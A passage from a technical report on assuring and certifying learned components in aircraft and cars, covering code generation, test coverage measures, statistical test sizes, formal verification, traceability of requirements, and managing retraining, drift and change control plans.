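The verified code may be too slow for a product. It can still serve as a trusted reference for testing faster implementations, according to *Dependable AI*, an announcement by group member Critical Software.

Certifiable code must also finish on time. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) explains that ACETONE generates code whose worst-case execution time engineers can estimate. The original version used one processor core. The extension keeps the C code for each layer and assigns the layers to several cores on a schedule fixed in advance. It adds a margin to the estimated times to allow for cores slowing one another down when they use the same memory, but doesn't analyse these delays.

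Aït-Aïssa and colleagues chose ordinary processors because they think aviation is not yet ready for dedicated accelerators, which are chips designed for neural-network calculations. Another team from Airbus and ONERA, Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues (2025), is working on an accelerator with a public design and wrote a new compiler for it, described in *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator*. The existing compiler, TVM, transformed a network so many times that engineers could hardly trace the result. The new one works in a few defined steps and saves the output of each, so a reviewer can follow a matrix from the network to the binary file.

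The accelerator multiplies 8-bit integers and adds the products in 32 bits. The largest possible product is 16,384, so it can add more than 131,000 products without overflowing. Adding integers requires no rounding, so the order of the additions doesn't change the sum, and an exact match is much easier to achieve. In simulation, a small network for recognising handwritten digits matched the reference result bit for bit, although Faure-Gignoux and colleagues still had to connect the network's five layers by hand.

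*Compilation and Execution of an Embeddable YOLO-NAS on the VTA* (2026) extends the compiler to industrial-scale image networks. The work was again done in simulation, and tests on the real chip are still to come. The compiler starts from ONNX files that already contain 8-bit integers, so an exact match with such a file does not rule out error from rounding the original weights. A team has to measure that error separately or verify the 8-bit model itself.

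### Why this link can be almost conventional

The link from description to code is much easier to justify than the link from requirement to model, because engineers can run the trained model to find out what the code should output for any input. They have no such reference for whether an image contains a pedestrian. Testing whether the code matches the trained model is therefore more like checking the ACAS Xu networks against the lookup tables they approximate.

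Reviewers can also trace the code to the description in the ordinary way. For example, one line in the description specifies a max-pooling layer with a border on the right and at the bottom, and a function in the C code implements it. If the function has an extra branch, like the mute branch in the speed warning, a reviewer can see that no line in the description justifies it. A reviewer can also confirm that the code contains the weight 0.8137 without knowing what that weight contributes to detecting pedestrians.

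The link between the trained and deployed models is still slightly weaker than the conventional one while exporters and code generators remain unqualified. Valot and colleagues say that without a qualified tool, engineers need either a tool with enough service experience or a review that compares the model before and after conversion. Even a perfect copy keeps the trained model's faults, so a detector that relies on snow to recognize bears will still do so on the target computer.

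### Fidelity after integration

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that, under the draft standard, engineers cannot verify fidelity to the trained model "at the level of individual items" and must assess it after integration. The reason is clearest when a team splits a network between two kinds of hardware, as in Gauffriau and colleagues' example of a board with ordinary processor cores and a programmable chip. The code for a core is a software item under DO-178C, while the circuit on the chip is a hardware item under DO-254, the corresponding hardware standard. Neither item computes the whole network, so testers cannot compare the output of either one with the trained model's.

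Testing each item against its own part of the description can miss small errors that grow between items. Suppose the first item's output is wrong by up to 0.001, and the second multiplies its input by 10 and adds an error of up to 0.001. Each passes a test with a tolerance of 0.001, yet the final output may be wrong by 0.011. Such tests can also miss mismatched interfaces. If one item sends colours in the order red, green, blue and the next reads them as blue, green, red, both may still meet their own specifications.

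Gauffriau and colleagues show formally that a network divided in their format behaves like the original. Their argument covers the order of operations and the exchange of data, but engineers still have to measure rounding differences on the real hardware. Tests of individual items still help locate faults.

If a constituent is only part of a single item, testers can make the comparison after assembling that item's software. EASA expects requirements-based tests in at least two environments: first with the constituent on the target platform, then with it installed in its subsystem, with representative connections to the other subsystems and the sensors. A test that started at the camera could reveal the swapped colours, which a test that fed stored images straight into the network would miss.

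## Tying test results to requirements

A faithful copy of a network repeats any errors in the original, so engineers also have to show that the network's outputs meet the requirements. For conventional code, they do this mostly by testing. A few readings are enough to test the speed warning's threshold, because a reviewer can see that the code treats every reading above 344 knots the same way. If a test fails, engineers correct the error in the code.

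Nobody can tell from a pedestrian detector's weights which other images it will treat like the one in a test, and missing one pedestrian does not violate a requirement to find 95% of them. The trace link therefore runs from the requirement to a whole set of images, and testers compare the number of misses with a limit. If the team trains on a missed image to fix the error, it can no longer use that image as a test, and the retraining may change the network's answers on other images.

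### Structural coverage

Structural coverage measures how much of a program's structure the tests have executed. Engineers run the tests they wrote from the requirements, then look for code that never ran. Such code means a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the program does something no requirement calls for, as with the mute branch in the speed warning.

DO-178C requires stricter coverage at higher assurance levels. Suppose the code sounds a warning if either the airspeed or the Mach number is too high.

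| Measure | Required from | Tests needed in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage: every statement runs | Level C | One in which the warning sounds |
| Decision coverage: every decision goes both ways | Level B | Also one in which it stays silent |
| Modified condition/decision coverage | Level A | Both values low; only airspeed high; only Mach number high |

Modified condition/decision coverage requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself (Chilenski and Miller, 1994, *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing*). Without the third test, the tests could miss a mistyped Mach limit and still achieve full decision coverage.

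Coverage can't reveal code that should exist but doesn't, such as a forgotten Mach limit.

### Full coverage from one input

A tiny network shows why this measure fails for learned components. The network below uses a shape's height h and width w, in metres, to decide whether the shape is a pedestrian:

neuron 1 = max(0, h − w)

neuron 2 = max(0, w − 0.2)

score = neuron 1 − neuron 2

A positive score means a pedestrian.

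| Shape | Height and width | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Score | Right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing adult | 1.8, 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Parked car | 1.5, 1.8 | 0 | 1.6 | −1.6 | Yes |
| Wheelchair user, from the side | 1.3, 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.7 | No |

The adult test case is enough to run every line of the program and activate both neurons. The wheelchair user test case runs the same lines and activates the same neurons, but the network gives the wrong answer. The fault is in the weights, which the coverage measure doesn't examine. Decision coverage is little better for a large network, because the main decision in a typical neuron is whether its sum is below zero, and one image will normally produce both outcomes among thousands of neurons.

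*DeepXplore* (2017) proposed counting neurons instead of lines of code. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. With a threshold of 0, the adult alone gives 100% coverage. With a threshold of 0.5, the adult covers only neuron 1, so a tester has to add a wider shape, such as the parked car. Coverage then reaches 100% and every test passes, but the fault remains.

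Published figures for neuron coverage also vary widely. *DeepXplore* reported that 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly all neurons. Differences in threshold and network probably explain much of the gap. The 2019 paper adds that unusual behaviour can still appear after coverage reaches 100%.

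Researchers have since proposed many refinements. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, compared six coverage measures, including a version of modified condition/decision coverage, and built a tool that calculates them all. The tool makes coverage easy to measure, but the evidence that coverage tracks quality is poor (*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, 2019).

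NLC, a leading measure from 2023, avoids thresholds by using the spread of the neurons' outputs. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that NLC can fall when testers add tests. Two tests that give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10 have a variance of 100. Adding two more, with outputs of +5 and −5, lowers it to 62.5. NLC's designers proposed ignoring any test that lowers the value, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, order alone could reduce it by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a team can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

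*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested several neuron coverage measures on transformers, the networks behind large language models. Inputs that the models got wrong added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with random noise. Coverage therefore rose mainly because the inputs were new, whether or not they exposed an error. The measures were better at judging how varied a test set was, giving the expected result in 26 of 33 configurations for one kind of variety and 30 of 33 for another. Neuron coverage may help a team notice that its tests are too similar, but it has not become a substitute for structural coverage.

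### How many images a claim needs

Without a usable coverage measure, testers need another way to decide when they have tested enough. They can use statistics if the requirement specifies a failure rate and a confidence level.

Suppose a network fails on a share p of its inputs. The probability that n independent inputs produce no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, this probability must be at most 5%:

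(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The inputs must also be a random sample of those the network will receive in operation. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) therefore expresses reliability as the probability that the network misclassifies a random input, with confidence bounds.

The lane-centring study derived a limit of 0.027 errors per frame for its detector, and testers need about 110 independent images without an error to support it. The study also limits its perception system to 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Supporting that limit would take about 640 million hours without a failure, or roughly 73,000 years of continuous driving. A fleet of 10,000 cars driving day and night would need more than seven years, and the network would have to stay unchanged throughout.

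Testers can check the limit per frame, but not the limit per hour. Success on 110 images supports the hourly requirement only through the calculation that converts one rate into the other, which depends on the growth factor that Shahbeigi and colleagues assumed for persistent errors. With a factor of 1.04 instead of 1.05, about 55 images would be enough, and with 1.06 testers would need more than 200. Tests on single images can't show which factor is right. Testers could use video to estimate how often an error persists into the next frame, but errors lasting anywhere near 143 frames would be too rare to study directly.

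When a failure is less severe, its allowed rate can be tested directly. Pai allows the No Entry sign detector to fail in 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations. About 15,000 independent recordings of taxi operations without a failure would support that figure, and the test would require no assumption about how one frame depends on the next. Collecting the recordings would be expensive, but an aircraft manufacturer could do it.

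A test that allows no failures often rejects good networks. Allowing some failures requires more images but rejects fewer good networks.

| Failures allowed | Independent images needed to show a rate below 0.027 | Chance that a network with a true rate of 0.01 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 33% |
| 1 | 174 | 48% |
| 10 | 625 | 95% |

The team has to choose a row before the test. If it starts with 110 images, sees one failure and then extends the test to 174, it has given the network two chances to pass.

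These numbers also apply to only one set of conditions. The National Academies want engineers to verify performance in each operating scenario and require lower error rates where the harm would be worse. If each of the 1,440 combinations in the earlier pedestrian example needed 110 images, the team would need about 158,000 images, including many that show scenes cars almost never encounter.

### Correlated frames and reused test sets

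The calculation counts independent images, and neighbouring video frames are far from independent. At 100 frames per second, a team could collect 110 frames in 1.1 seconds, all showing the same stretch of road. A standard correction for N frames from clips of m frames each is

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between errors within a clip. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the network gets either every frame in a clip right or every frame wrong. With 100 clips of 100 frames each and a correlation of 0.9, the 10,000 frames are worth about 111 independent images. Adding clips from new roads therefore helps much more than making the existing clips longer.

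Reusing a test set also weakens the evidence because each new network tested is another chance to pass by luck. A network with a true error rate of 0.027 has a 5% chance of passing the test on 110 images. If a team tests 20 such networks, each on fresh images, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. If the team reuses the same images, this chance is harder to calculate because the networks may fail on the same ones.

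A team that plans for up to 20 attempts can limit the overall chance of a lucky pass by making each attempt harder to pass. With 219 images and no failures allowed, that chance is 0.25% per attempt and at most 5% overall. This holds even if the team reuses the same images, as long as the developers learn only that a version failed. If they also learn which images it failed on, they can adjust the next version to fit them, and testers need a new set. The National Academies recommend that a separate verification team collect its own data, which makes developers less likely to learn this.

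### Other evidence and the requirements it can answer

Some requirements don't concern an error rate on ordinary images, so testers need other kinds of evidence for them.

| Evidence | Example of a requirement it can answer | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation bound | The average error in operation is within 2 percentage points of the test result | Rare conditions hardly affect an average |
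| Robustness test | Noise lowers accuracy by no more than a stated amount | Testers try only some of the possible changes |
| Formal verification | The answer stays the same for every pixel change up to a stated size | Somebody has to write the property as a formula |

EASA's objective LM-04 asks for a generalisation bound. The bounds based on a model's complexity are usually too loose, but a bound based on a test set can be useful. If n independent test images had no influence on the design, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error rate in operation differs from the test result by at most

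ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

With 10,000 images and δ of 1%, ε is 1.6 percentage points. Reducing ε to 0.1 points would take about 2.6 million images. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the purpose of such evidence is to show that the model will not fail on new inputs, but a bound on the average cannot show this.

Robustness tests measure how a network performs when testers alter its input. Testers may add blur or noise, or use an adversarial attack, which searches for a small change that makes the network fail. The National Academies reported in 2025 that networks had not got much above 70% accuracy on RobustBench, an established benchmark for such attacks. A network at that level could not meet a requirement to withstand attacks in 99% of cases. The figure matters less for a requirement about fog or sensor noise, because those changes are not chosen to make the network fail. Robustness tests are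 also better at showing that a network fails a requirement than that it meets one, since a single failure can disprove a claim that the network withstands every small change.

Formal verification can prove such a claim. In the tiny network, suppose the camera measures height and width to within 0.1 m. The adult's measured height is then between 1.7 and 1.9 m, and the width between 0.4 and 0.6 m. Neuron 1 is at least 1.7 − 0.6 = 1.1, and neuron 2 is at most 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The score is therefore at least 0.7, so the network recognises this adult for any measurement error within those limits, which no finite number of tests could show.

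Tools apply similar reasoning to much larger networks. Eight teams ran their tools on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks at the 2025 verification competition (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The organisers used common file formats for the networks and properties, and hardware of equal cost.

The National Academies nevertheless concluded in 2025 that these methods do not scale to large, deep networks and cover only narrow classes of change, so engineers have to rely on testing. Specifying the property to prove is an even harder problem. An engineer can write a formula for "the answer doesn't change when each pixel changes by up to 3%", but nobody knows how to write one for "the image contains a pedestrian". A proof around one image also doesn't show that the original answer was right, so the same calculation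 on the tiny network could prove that it consistently misses the wheelchair user.

### Verification specifications as data

A project that uses all these methods must connect each proof, count and ordinary test result to a requirement. VNVSPEC, a tool Arief and colleagues published in July 2026, stores these connections as a directed graph whose nodes are requirements, metrics, tests and results. Each link has a type, such as "derives from" or "verifies". The tool rejects any link that would create a loop, so that results can always pass upward from tests to requirements.

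In one example, a medical service must not return a diagnosis when input quality is outside the operational design domain (ODD). An engineer derives a narrower requirement that the software must reject images with a blur metric above 0.35. A test on a set of blurred images verifies this narrower requirement. The developer marks the test with the requirement's identifier, and the tool records the result as evidence whenever the test runs.

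The verdict is pass, fail or inconclusive. By default, a requirement is inconclusive if it has no failures but some inconclusive evidence, or if it should have a test but has none. Arief and colleagues apply the same caution to formal verification with CROWN, a method that calculates guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs. If the bounds show that the property holds for every image and every permitted change, the verdict is pass. If they don't, the verdict is inconclusive, because the bounds may be too loose. Only an actual input that violates the property justifies a fail. Assessors can also see whether a verdict is based on a sample or a proof.

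The example shows that much still depends on the requirement's author. The requirement measures blur by the variance of the Laplacian, which is normally higher for sharp images, so software that followed it literally would reject the sharp ones. A test on blurred images should expose this mistake. The acceptance criterion also requires a 100% rejection rate on the blurred set but sets no minimum number of images. Software could meet it by rejecting all ten images in a set of ten, even though the true failure rate could still be up to 26% at 95% confidence.

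The tool can also create links automatically by searching for requirement identifiers in test names and comments. This saves work but has the same weakness as having a programmer type an identifier above a function. A comment saying that a test does not yet cover a requirement would presumably still link the test to that requirement.

Arief and colleagues evaluated VNVSPEC mainly on itself. In its own specification, 449 tests verify 36 requirements, and the latest published assessment had passing evidence for all 36. A full check of the specification took 0.54 seconds, and running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of requirements, up to 10,000. The team also planted defects in the 36 requirements to see whether the tool's quality checker would find them.

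| Planted defect | Found |
|---|---|
| Escape clause, such as "where possible" | 36 of 36 |
| Acceptance criteria removed | 36 of 36 |
| Vague terms, such as "fast" | 17 of 36 |
| Second requirement added to the same sentence | 0 of 36 |

Many of the vague terms were not counted because the original sentence had already triggered the same warning. The checker looks only at wording, so it can't detect when a precisely worded requirement is wrong.

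The results are good evidence that the tool is fast enough to run after every code change, but weak evidence that it would help certify a learned component, because VNVSPEC is itself ordinary software. Arief and colleagues acknowledge that no outside team has tested it and that they have not measured how much effort it saves in preparing for an audit.

### Adding scores together

A simpler way to combine evidence is to give each piece a score. Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, propose this for software at Level D. Reviewers and automated checks score each activity from 0 to 100. A weighted sum of the activities gives a score for each process, and a weighted sum of the processes gives the final score:

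S = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + w₄S₄

A score below 60 means "insufficient" assurance, 60 to 70 "limited", 70 to 80 "moderate", 80 to 90 "strong" and 90 or more "optimal". The case study is Air Sight, a network that identifies military and civilian vehicles from a surveillance aircraft.

| Process | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 78.2 | 0.30 | 23.5 |
| Verification and validation | 90.0 | 0.35 | 31.5 |
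| Quality assurance | 52.5 | 0.20 | 10.5 |
| Configuration management | 61.5 | 0.15 | 9.2 |
| Total | | | 74.7 |

The total indicates moderate assurance, and Sridhar and colleagues conclude that Air Sight meets the criteria for Level D. But quality assurance scored 52.5, which is insufficient on their scale, partly because operators had difficulty interpreting the network's decisions in complex, fast-changing situations, a problem that good results in other areas do not fix.

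A weighted sum can hide a much worse failure. Robustness testing makes up a quarter of the verification score, so it contributes only about 8 points to the total. If Air Sight had scored 0 for robustness instead of 92, the total would have been 66.6, which still counts as limited assurance. DO-178C does not allow this trade-off, because an applicant has to satisfy every objective for the software's level.

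The scores also don't show an assessor the underlying measurements. When Sridhar and colleagues added noise to the images, the network's recall was 75%, so it missed a quarter of the vehicles. That may be acceptable for an advisory system, but an assessor has to compare the recall with a requirement to decide, and a robustness score of 92 includes neither. A team could still use the scores to decide where to work next. To use them for approval, it would need at least a minimum score for each activity, with each minimum based on a requirement.

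## Keeping the model and the system documents consistent through change

Test results apply to one version of a network under the conditions in which it was tested. Cars and aircraft then stay in service for years, while suppliers replace parts and engineers retrain networks. A project's artefacts are consistent if they don't contradict one another and the reason for each trace link still holds for the current versions.

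*TVR* (Niu, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a study of links between car requirements, cites the example of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter. The mission's directives specified metric units, but the supporting software produced imperial ones, and NASA lost the $327 million mission.

### Suspect links

A suspect link is a trace link that someone must re-examine because an artefact at one end has changed. Suppose the manufacturer of the aircraft with the speed warning lowers V<sub>MO</sub> from 340 to 330 knots, and an engineer changes the system requirement from 346 to 336. The links from that requirement to the high-level requirements for airspeed and Mach number become suspect. A reviewer finds 344 in the airspeed requirement and changes it to 334, which makes that requirement's links to the code and tests suspect. The Mach limit hasn't changed, so the reviewer clears the link to the Mach requirement.

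Teams often skip this review. Niu and colleagues report that engineers may change a high-level requirement without updating the ones below it, or delete a requirement and leave its links in place. Their industrial partner spends several weeks a year checking links by hand.

Change-impact analysis means assessing what a change will affect before anyone makes it. According to *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 both require it. In *ProMoTA* (2026), a tool for this analysis, an engineer selects one element, and the software follows the trace links to list all the code connected to it, directly or indirectly. The engineer then examines the list. For the change to V<sub>MO</sub>, the list would include the function that compares airspeed with the limit but not the one that calculates airspeed from pressures.

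This saves work only if code outside the list behaves as it did before. That is usually a reasonable assumption for conventional code, because an unchanged function gives the same output for the same input. Engineers can also compare the old and new files line by line to confirm that nothing else has changed.

### Why retraining is different

In the tiny network from the previous section, neuron 2 was max(0, w − 0.2), and the network missed a wheelchair user 1.3 m high and 1.1 m wide. Suppose retraining changes the 0.2 to 1.0. The wheelchair user's score rises from −0.7 to 0.1, so the network now detects this person. But the score of a rubbish container 1.4 m high and 1.0 m wide also rises, from −0.4 to 0.4, so the network now classifies it as a pedestrian. Nobody intended to change how the network classifies containers, and no trace link connects containers to wheelchair users.

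Retraining a large network changes almost all of its weights, even if the team has added only a few training images. A line-by-line comparison marks the whole weight file as new, and impact analysis can show only that any output may have changed. Retraining just the last few layers changes fewer weights, but every image still passes through those layers, so any output may still change.

### Replacing the lane detector's camera

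Suppose the maker of the lane-centring car replaces its camera. The old camera took 100 frames per second. The new one takes 50 and works better in low sun, but blurs more at night. The software still shrinks each picture to the same size before passing it to the network, which the team retrains.

| Artefact | Links that become suspect | Links that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Limits counted in frames; error limit for a single frame | Limits in metres, in seconds or per hour of driving |
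| Operating domain | ODD parameters that depend on the camera, such as blur and contrast | Roads, weather and speeds in which the whole car operates |
| Data | Links from old images to the ODD | Links from old images to their labels and sources |
| Model | Links from requirements to the old network's performance | Link from the architecture to the size of the input |
| Deployed code | Evidence that the code matches the trained network | Links from each function to the layer it implements |
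| Tests | Every result from the old network or the old images | Definitions of the metrics |
| Safety analysis | Assumed failure rates, delays and camera faults | Severity of leaving the lane |

The requirements show how easily a team could miss a suspect link. The limit of 143 consecutive frames with excessive position error used to equal 1.43 seconds, or 44 m of road. At 50 frames per second, it equals 2.86 seconds and 89 m, although nobody has edited the requirement. The limit should now be 71 frames. The tracker's limit of 0.94 seconds needs no correction because it is stated in seconds.

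The limit for a single frame depends on a less visible assumption, that errors grow by a factor of 1.05 from one frame to the next. If the team puts 71 frames into the earlier formula and keeps this factor, the permitted error rate rises from 0.027 to 0.134. But each frame now covers twice as much time, so the equivalent factor is 1.05², or about 1.10, and the limit becomes 0.024. The formula has other faults, but even a sound formula could produce a requirement several times too lenient if the team forgot an assumption behind it.

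The old images are still labelled correctly, but they no longer match the input the network will receive from the new camera. Engineers could use Werner's tables to find the affected ODD attributes. The team could alter the old images to imitate the new camera, but it would then need evidence that the imitation is good enough.

If the team keeps the network without retraining it, the weight file, its hash, and the evidence that the deployed code matches the file all stay the same. The test results are still suspect because the network's inputs have changed, and a tool that monitors only the weight file would not detect that change.

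*Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes earlier work that marked each part of a safety argument to be reused, rechecked or revised. The same marks suit trace links. In this case, the team should start with the requirements and the safety analysis, because testers who used the old limit of 143 frames would have to repeat their work.

### Better on average, worse on some images

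Some months later, the team retrains the detector on more images from the new camera. It runs the old and new networks on the same 10,000 test images. The old network makes 270 errors. The new one fixes 140 of them and adds 90, for a total of 220.

| | New network right | New network wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old network right | 9,640 | 90 | 9,730 |
| Old network wrong | 140 | 130 | 270 |
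| Total | 9,780 | 220 | 10,000 |

The error rate falls from 2.7% to 2.2%. The new network corrects 140 of the old network's errors but makes 90 new ones. If the images are independent, the improvement is unlikely to be luck, because two equally good networks would produce a split this uneven only about once in a thousand tests. Yet 41% of the new network's errors are on images that the old one got right.

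Researchers call these negative flips. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) divides their number by the number of test images, which gives 0.90% here. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides by only the number of images the old model got right, which gives 0.92%.

The average doesn't show where the 90 new errors are. Suppose 60 of them are among 400 pictures of worn markings in rain, where the old network made 10 errors, none of which the new one fixes. The error rate in these conditions rises from 2.5% to 17.5%. The update would pass a requirement on the average but fail one set for each part of the ODD.

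An update that improves a model's performance only slightly can still change many of its outputs. *MUSCLE* (2024) found that language model updates with smaller performance gains produced more negative flips, where the old model was right and the new one is wrong. In some cases the rate exceeded 60%. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) gives one reason, which is that the old model may have classified an image correctly by such a narrow margin that a slight shift in the decision boundary makes the classification wrong.

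The 2026 study found no signal that universally predicted which of a language model's correct answers an update would turn wrong. A team therefore has to run both versions and compare their outputs image by image. Before the test, it can set a limit on negative flips, and a stricter one for scenes where an error could cause an accident. Engineers should also look at the 90 images themselves.

### When only the world changes

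Data drift occurs when a model's data become outdated or no longer match actual conditions (Husen, Washizaki and colleagues, 2023, *Metamodel-Based Multi-View Modeling Framework for Machine Learning Systems*). Suppose the lane detector is wrong on 1.5% of frames with clear markings and 13.5% of frames with worn ones. If 10% of frames show worn markings, its overall error rate is 2.7%. If road authorities then spend less on paint and the share of frames with worn markings doubles to 20%, the error rate rises to 3.9%. The files containing the requirements, weights and test results have not changed, so no traceability link is marked as suspect.

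One remedy is to record the assumptions about the world behind the links as an artefact too. For example, the team could record that at most 12% of frames show worn markings, and check this every month on pictures from cars in service. If the share exceeds 12%, the links from the ODD to the data and tests become suspect, just as they would if an engineer had edited the ODD. Husen and colleagues propose a similar approach that links each layer of monitoring to the requirements developers must reconsider when a check fails.

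Checking the assumption also requires fewer labeled frames than checking the error rate. About 100 independent frames would usually be enough to detect a rise from 10% to 20% in worn markings, whereas detecting the rise in errors from 2.7% to 3.9% would take about 1,800.

Drift is harder to detect when the images stay the same but their correct labels change. For example, if an authority opens the hard shoulder to traffic at busy times, a solid line that used to mark the edge of the road now separates two lanes. A monitor that compares new images with old ones would find no difference. The team needs to link its labelling instructions to the traffic rules and have someone check whether the rules have changed.

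### Learned components in the system model

Artefacts are easier to keep consistent if engineers store each fact only once. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that 61% of companies use only word processors and spreadsheets for requirements. In such files, the camera's frame rate may appear in a requirement, a test plan and a safety analysis, with nothing to connect the copies.

In model-based systems engineering, a team instead keeps a shared model of the system, often in SysML (Systems Modeling Language). SysML has standard elements for requirements, parts and behaviour, and for the relations between them, such as the relation between a requirement and the part that satisfies it. A team could add the lane detector as a part, with its weight file's hash, its data set's version, and its required and measured recall as properties. The shared model could also calculate the frame limit from 1.43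 seconds and the camera's frame rate, so replacing the camera would automatically change the limit from 143 frames to 71.

Husen and colleagues use a metamodel to specify how business goals, training plans and safety arguments should relate, because SysML alone doesn't. The metamodel defines the kinds of element a model may contain and how they may connect. In an earlier project on highway driving, one group described an object detector's operating conditions only in general terms on a planning sheet, while another identified rain as a risk in the safety argument. Nobody could tell whether the training data had to include rain. The metamodel links these two elements, so a reviewer knows to compare them.

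In a small experiment, three people looked for inconsistencies in linked models and found 9, while three others searched ordinary written specifications and found 12, a third more (the paper gives the difference as 50%). The first group found most of its inconsistencies by comparing connected elements, whereas the second relied entirely on experience and intuition. The counts include anything each group agreed was an inconsistency, and the first group had to navigate the models without the support tool. With three people in each group, the experiment can't show which approach is better.

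*IDDMBSE* (Baras, Damera and colleagues, 2026) goes further by adding a data-driven loop to every step of model-based systems engineering. Engineers first use calculations to rule out designs that can't meet the requirements. They then run simulations and experiments where the calculations leave the most doubt, and feed the measurements back into the SysML model. The model includes a robot's perception, planning and control software as part of the system, with its own links to requirements.

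Their demonstrations used a ground robot:

- To choose its sensors, they started with 8,192 combinations of lidar, laser and cameras. An optimisation program reduced these to 92, and the team simulated only seven.
- To make obstacle detection safer, they enlarged the detector's boxes by an amount calculated from labelled simulations, so that the boxes would cover the obstacles with a chosen probability.
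- For a team of three robots, they divided the fleet's requirements into a mission for each robot and translated each mission into a logical formula. Software then scored the path each robot took. A positive score means that the path satisfied the formula, and the scores were 0.199, −0.04 and 0.999.

The second robot had slightly violated its mission, although the planning software had treated it as a constraint. The tool wrote the score back into the robot's element in the SysML model, so an engineer could trace the fleet requirement to the robot's measured behaviour and back.

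Baras and colleagues did not compare their method with ordinary practice, so the demonstrations don't show how much effort it saves or how many inconsistencies it prevents. They also didn't replace a sensor afterwards to check whether the model identified the right suspect links. They describe the connection between the current SysML tools and the robot's software as brittle, and plan to move to SysML v2, a text-based version that other programs can query directly.

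### Links that software can follow

A link in a spreadsheet may contain only the name of another document. Wei and colleagues create links that also record the exact location of each element and a hash of the requirement's text. When the current hash no longer matches the recorded one, software marks the requirement as changed and follows the links to everything that depends on it, in effect finding suspect links automatically.

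They tested this on the safety controller of an underwater vehicle. They changed each of 18 requirements in turn, in ten sets of models generated by each of three language models, and the software identified exactly the right elements every time. The software only had to look up the links for these requirements, which already matched an expert's, so it was bound to give the expert's answer. Other links were less reliable. For one language model, 27% of the links to the controller's behaviour pointed to elements that did not exist. Six participants took between 35 and 62 minutes to trace one change by hand, and about a minute to check the automated result.

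The controller contained no learned component. For a network, this approach would mark too many links as suspect. If a team adds one image to a set of 50,000, the data set's hash changes, and every link to it becomes suspect. With a separate hash for each part of the operating domain, the team could see that the change affected only, say, the images of roundabouts at night. But once the team retrains the network, the weights have a single new hash, and all their test results become suspect, whichever image was added.

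### Agreeing changes in advance

If every retraining makes all the test results suspect, a regulator may have to approve the product again each time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers agree on some changes in advance through a change control plan. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan describes the intended modifications, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. The agency reviews the plan with the original application, and the company then needs no new application for each change the plan covers.

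The method has to cover data management, retraining, performance evaluation and updates. The FDA also expects traceability between each planned modification and the part of the method that applies to it. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has proposed a similar document (IMDRF, 2025). The plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them for 28 of the 168 machine-learning-enabled devices the agency authorised in 2024.

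The company IMVARIA followed a plan to update Fibresolve, which reads chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The original version used only the scan. The new one adds a second network that also uses age, sex and lung capacity. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the company, ran both versions on data from the same 300 patients.

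| | Original version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified | 34 of 83 | 37 of 83 |
| Patients without it whom it cleared | 188 of 217 | 191 of 217 |
| Correct in total | 222 | 228 |

The two versions disagreed on ten patients, and the new version got six more right overall, so it must have corrected eight diagnoses and introduced two errors. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time, so the evidence of improvement is weak. The study's own test gave a p-value of 1.00, but it seems to have compared how often each version diagnosed the disease (63 times for both) rather than how often each was right.

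The plan required evidence that the update had not lowered either rate by 10 percentage points or more, and the new version easily met this requirement. Ten points is a wide margin for a product that finds only 41% of cases in this group. But if the company compares every update with the original version, small losses can't add up over a series of updates. The design also protects some patients from negative flips, because the software uses the original version when it has no measurement of lung capacity, as it did for 29 of the 300.

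A similar plan for the lane detector could permit retraining on more images from the same camera, with a maximum error rate for each part of the ODD and a limit on negative flips. It would not cover a new camera, because the requirements and safety analysis would have to change too. The company would also need fresh test images from time to time.

### Digital twins

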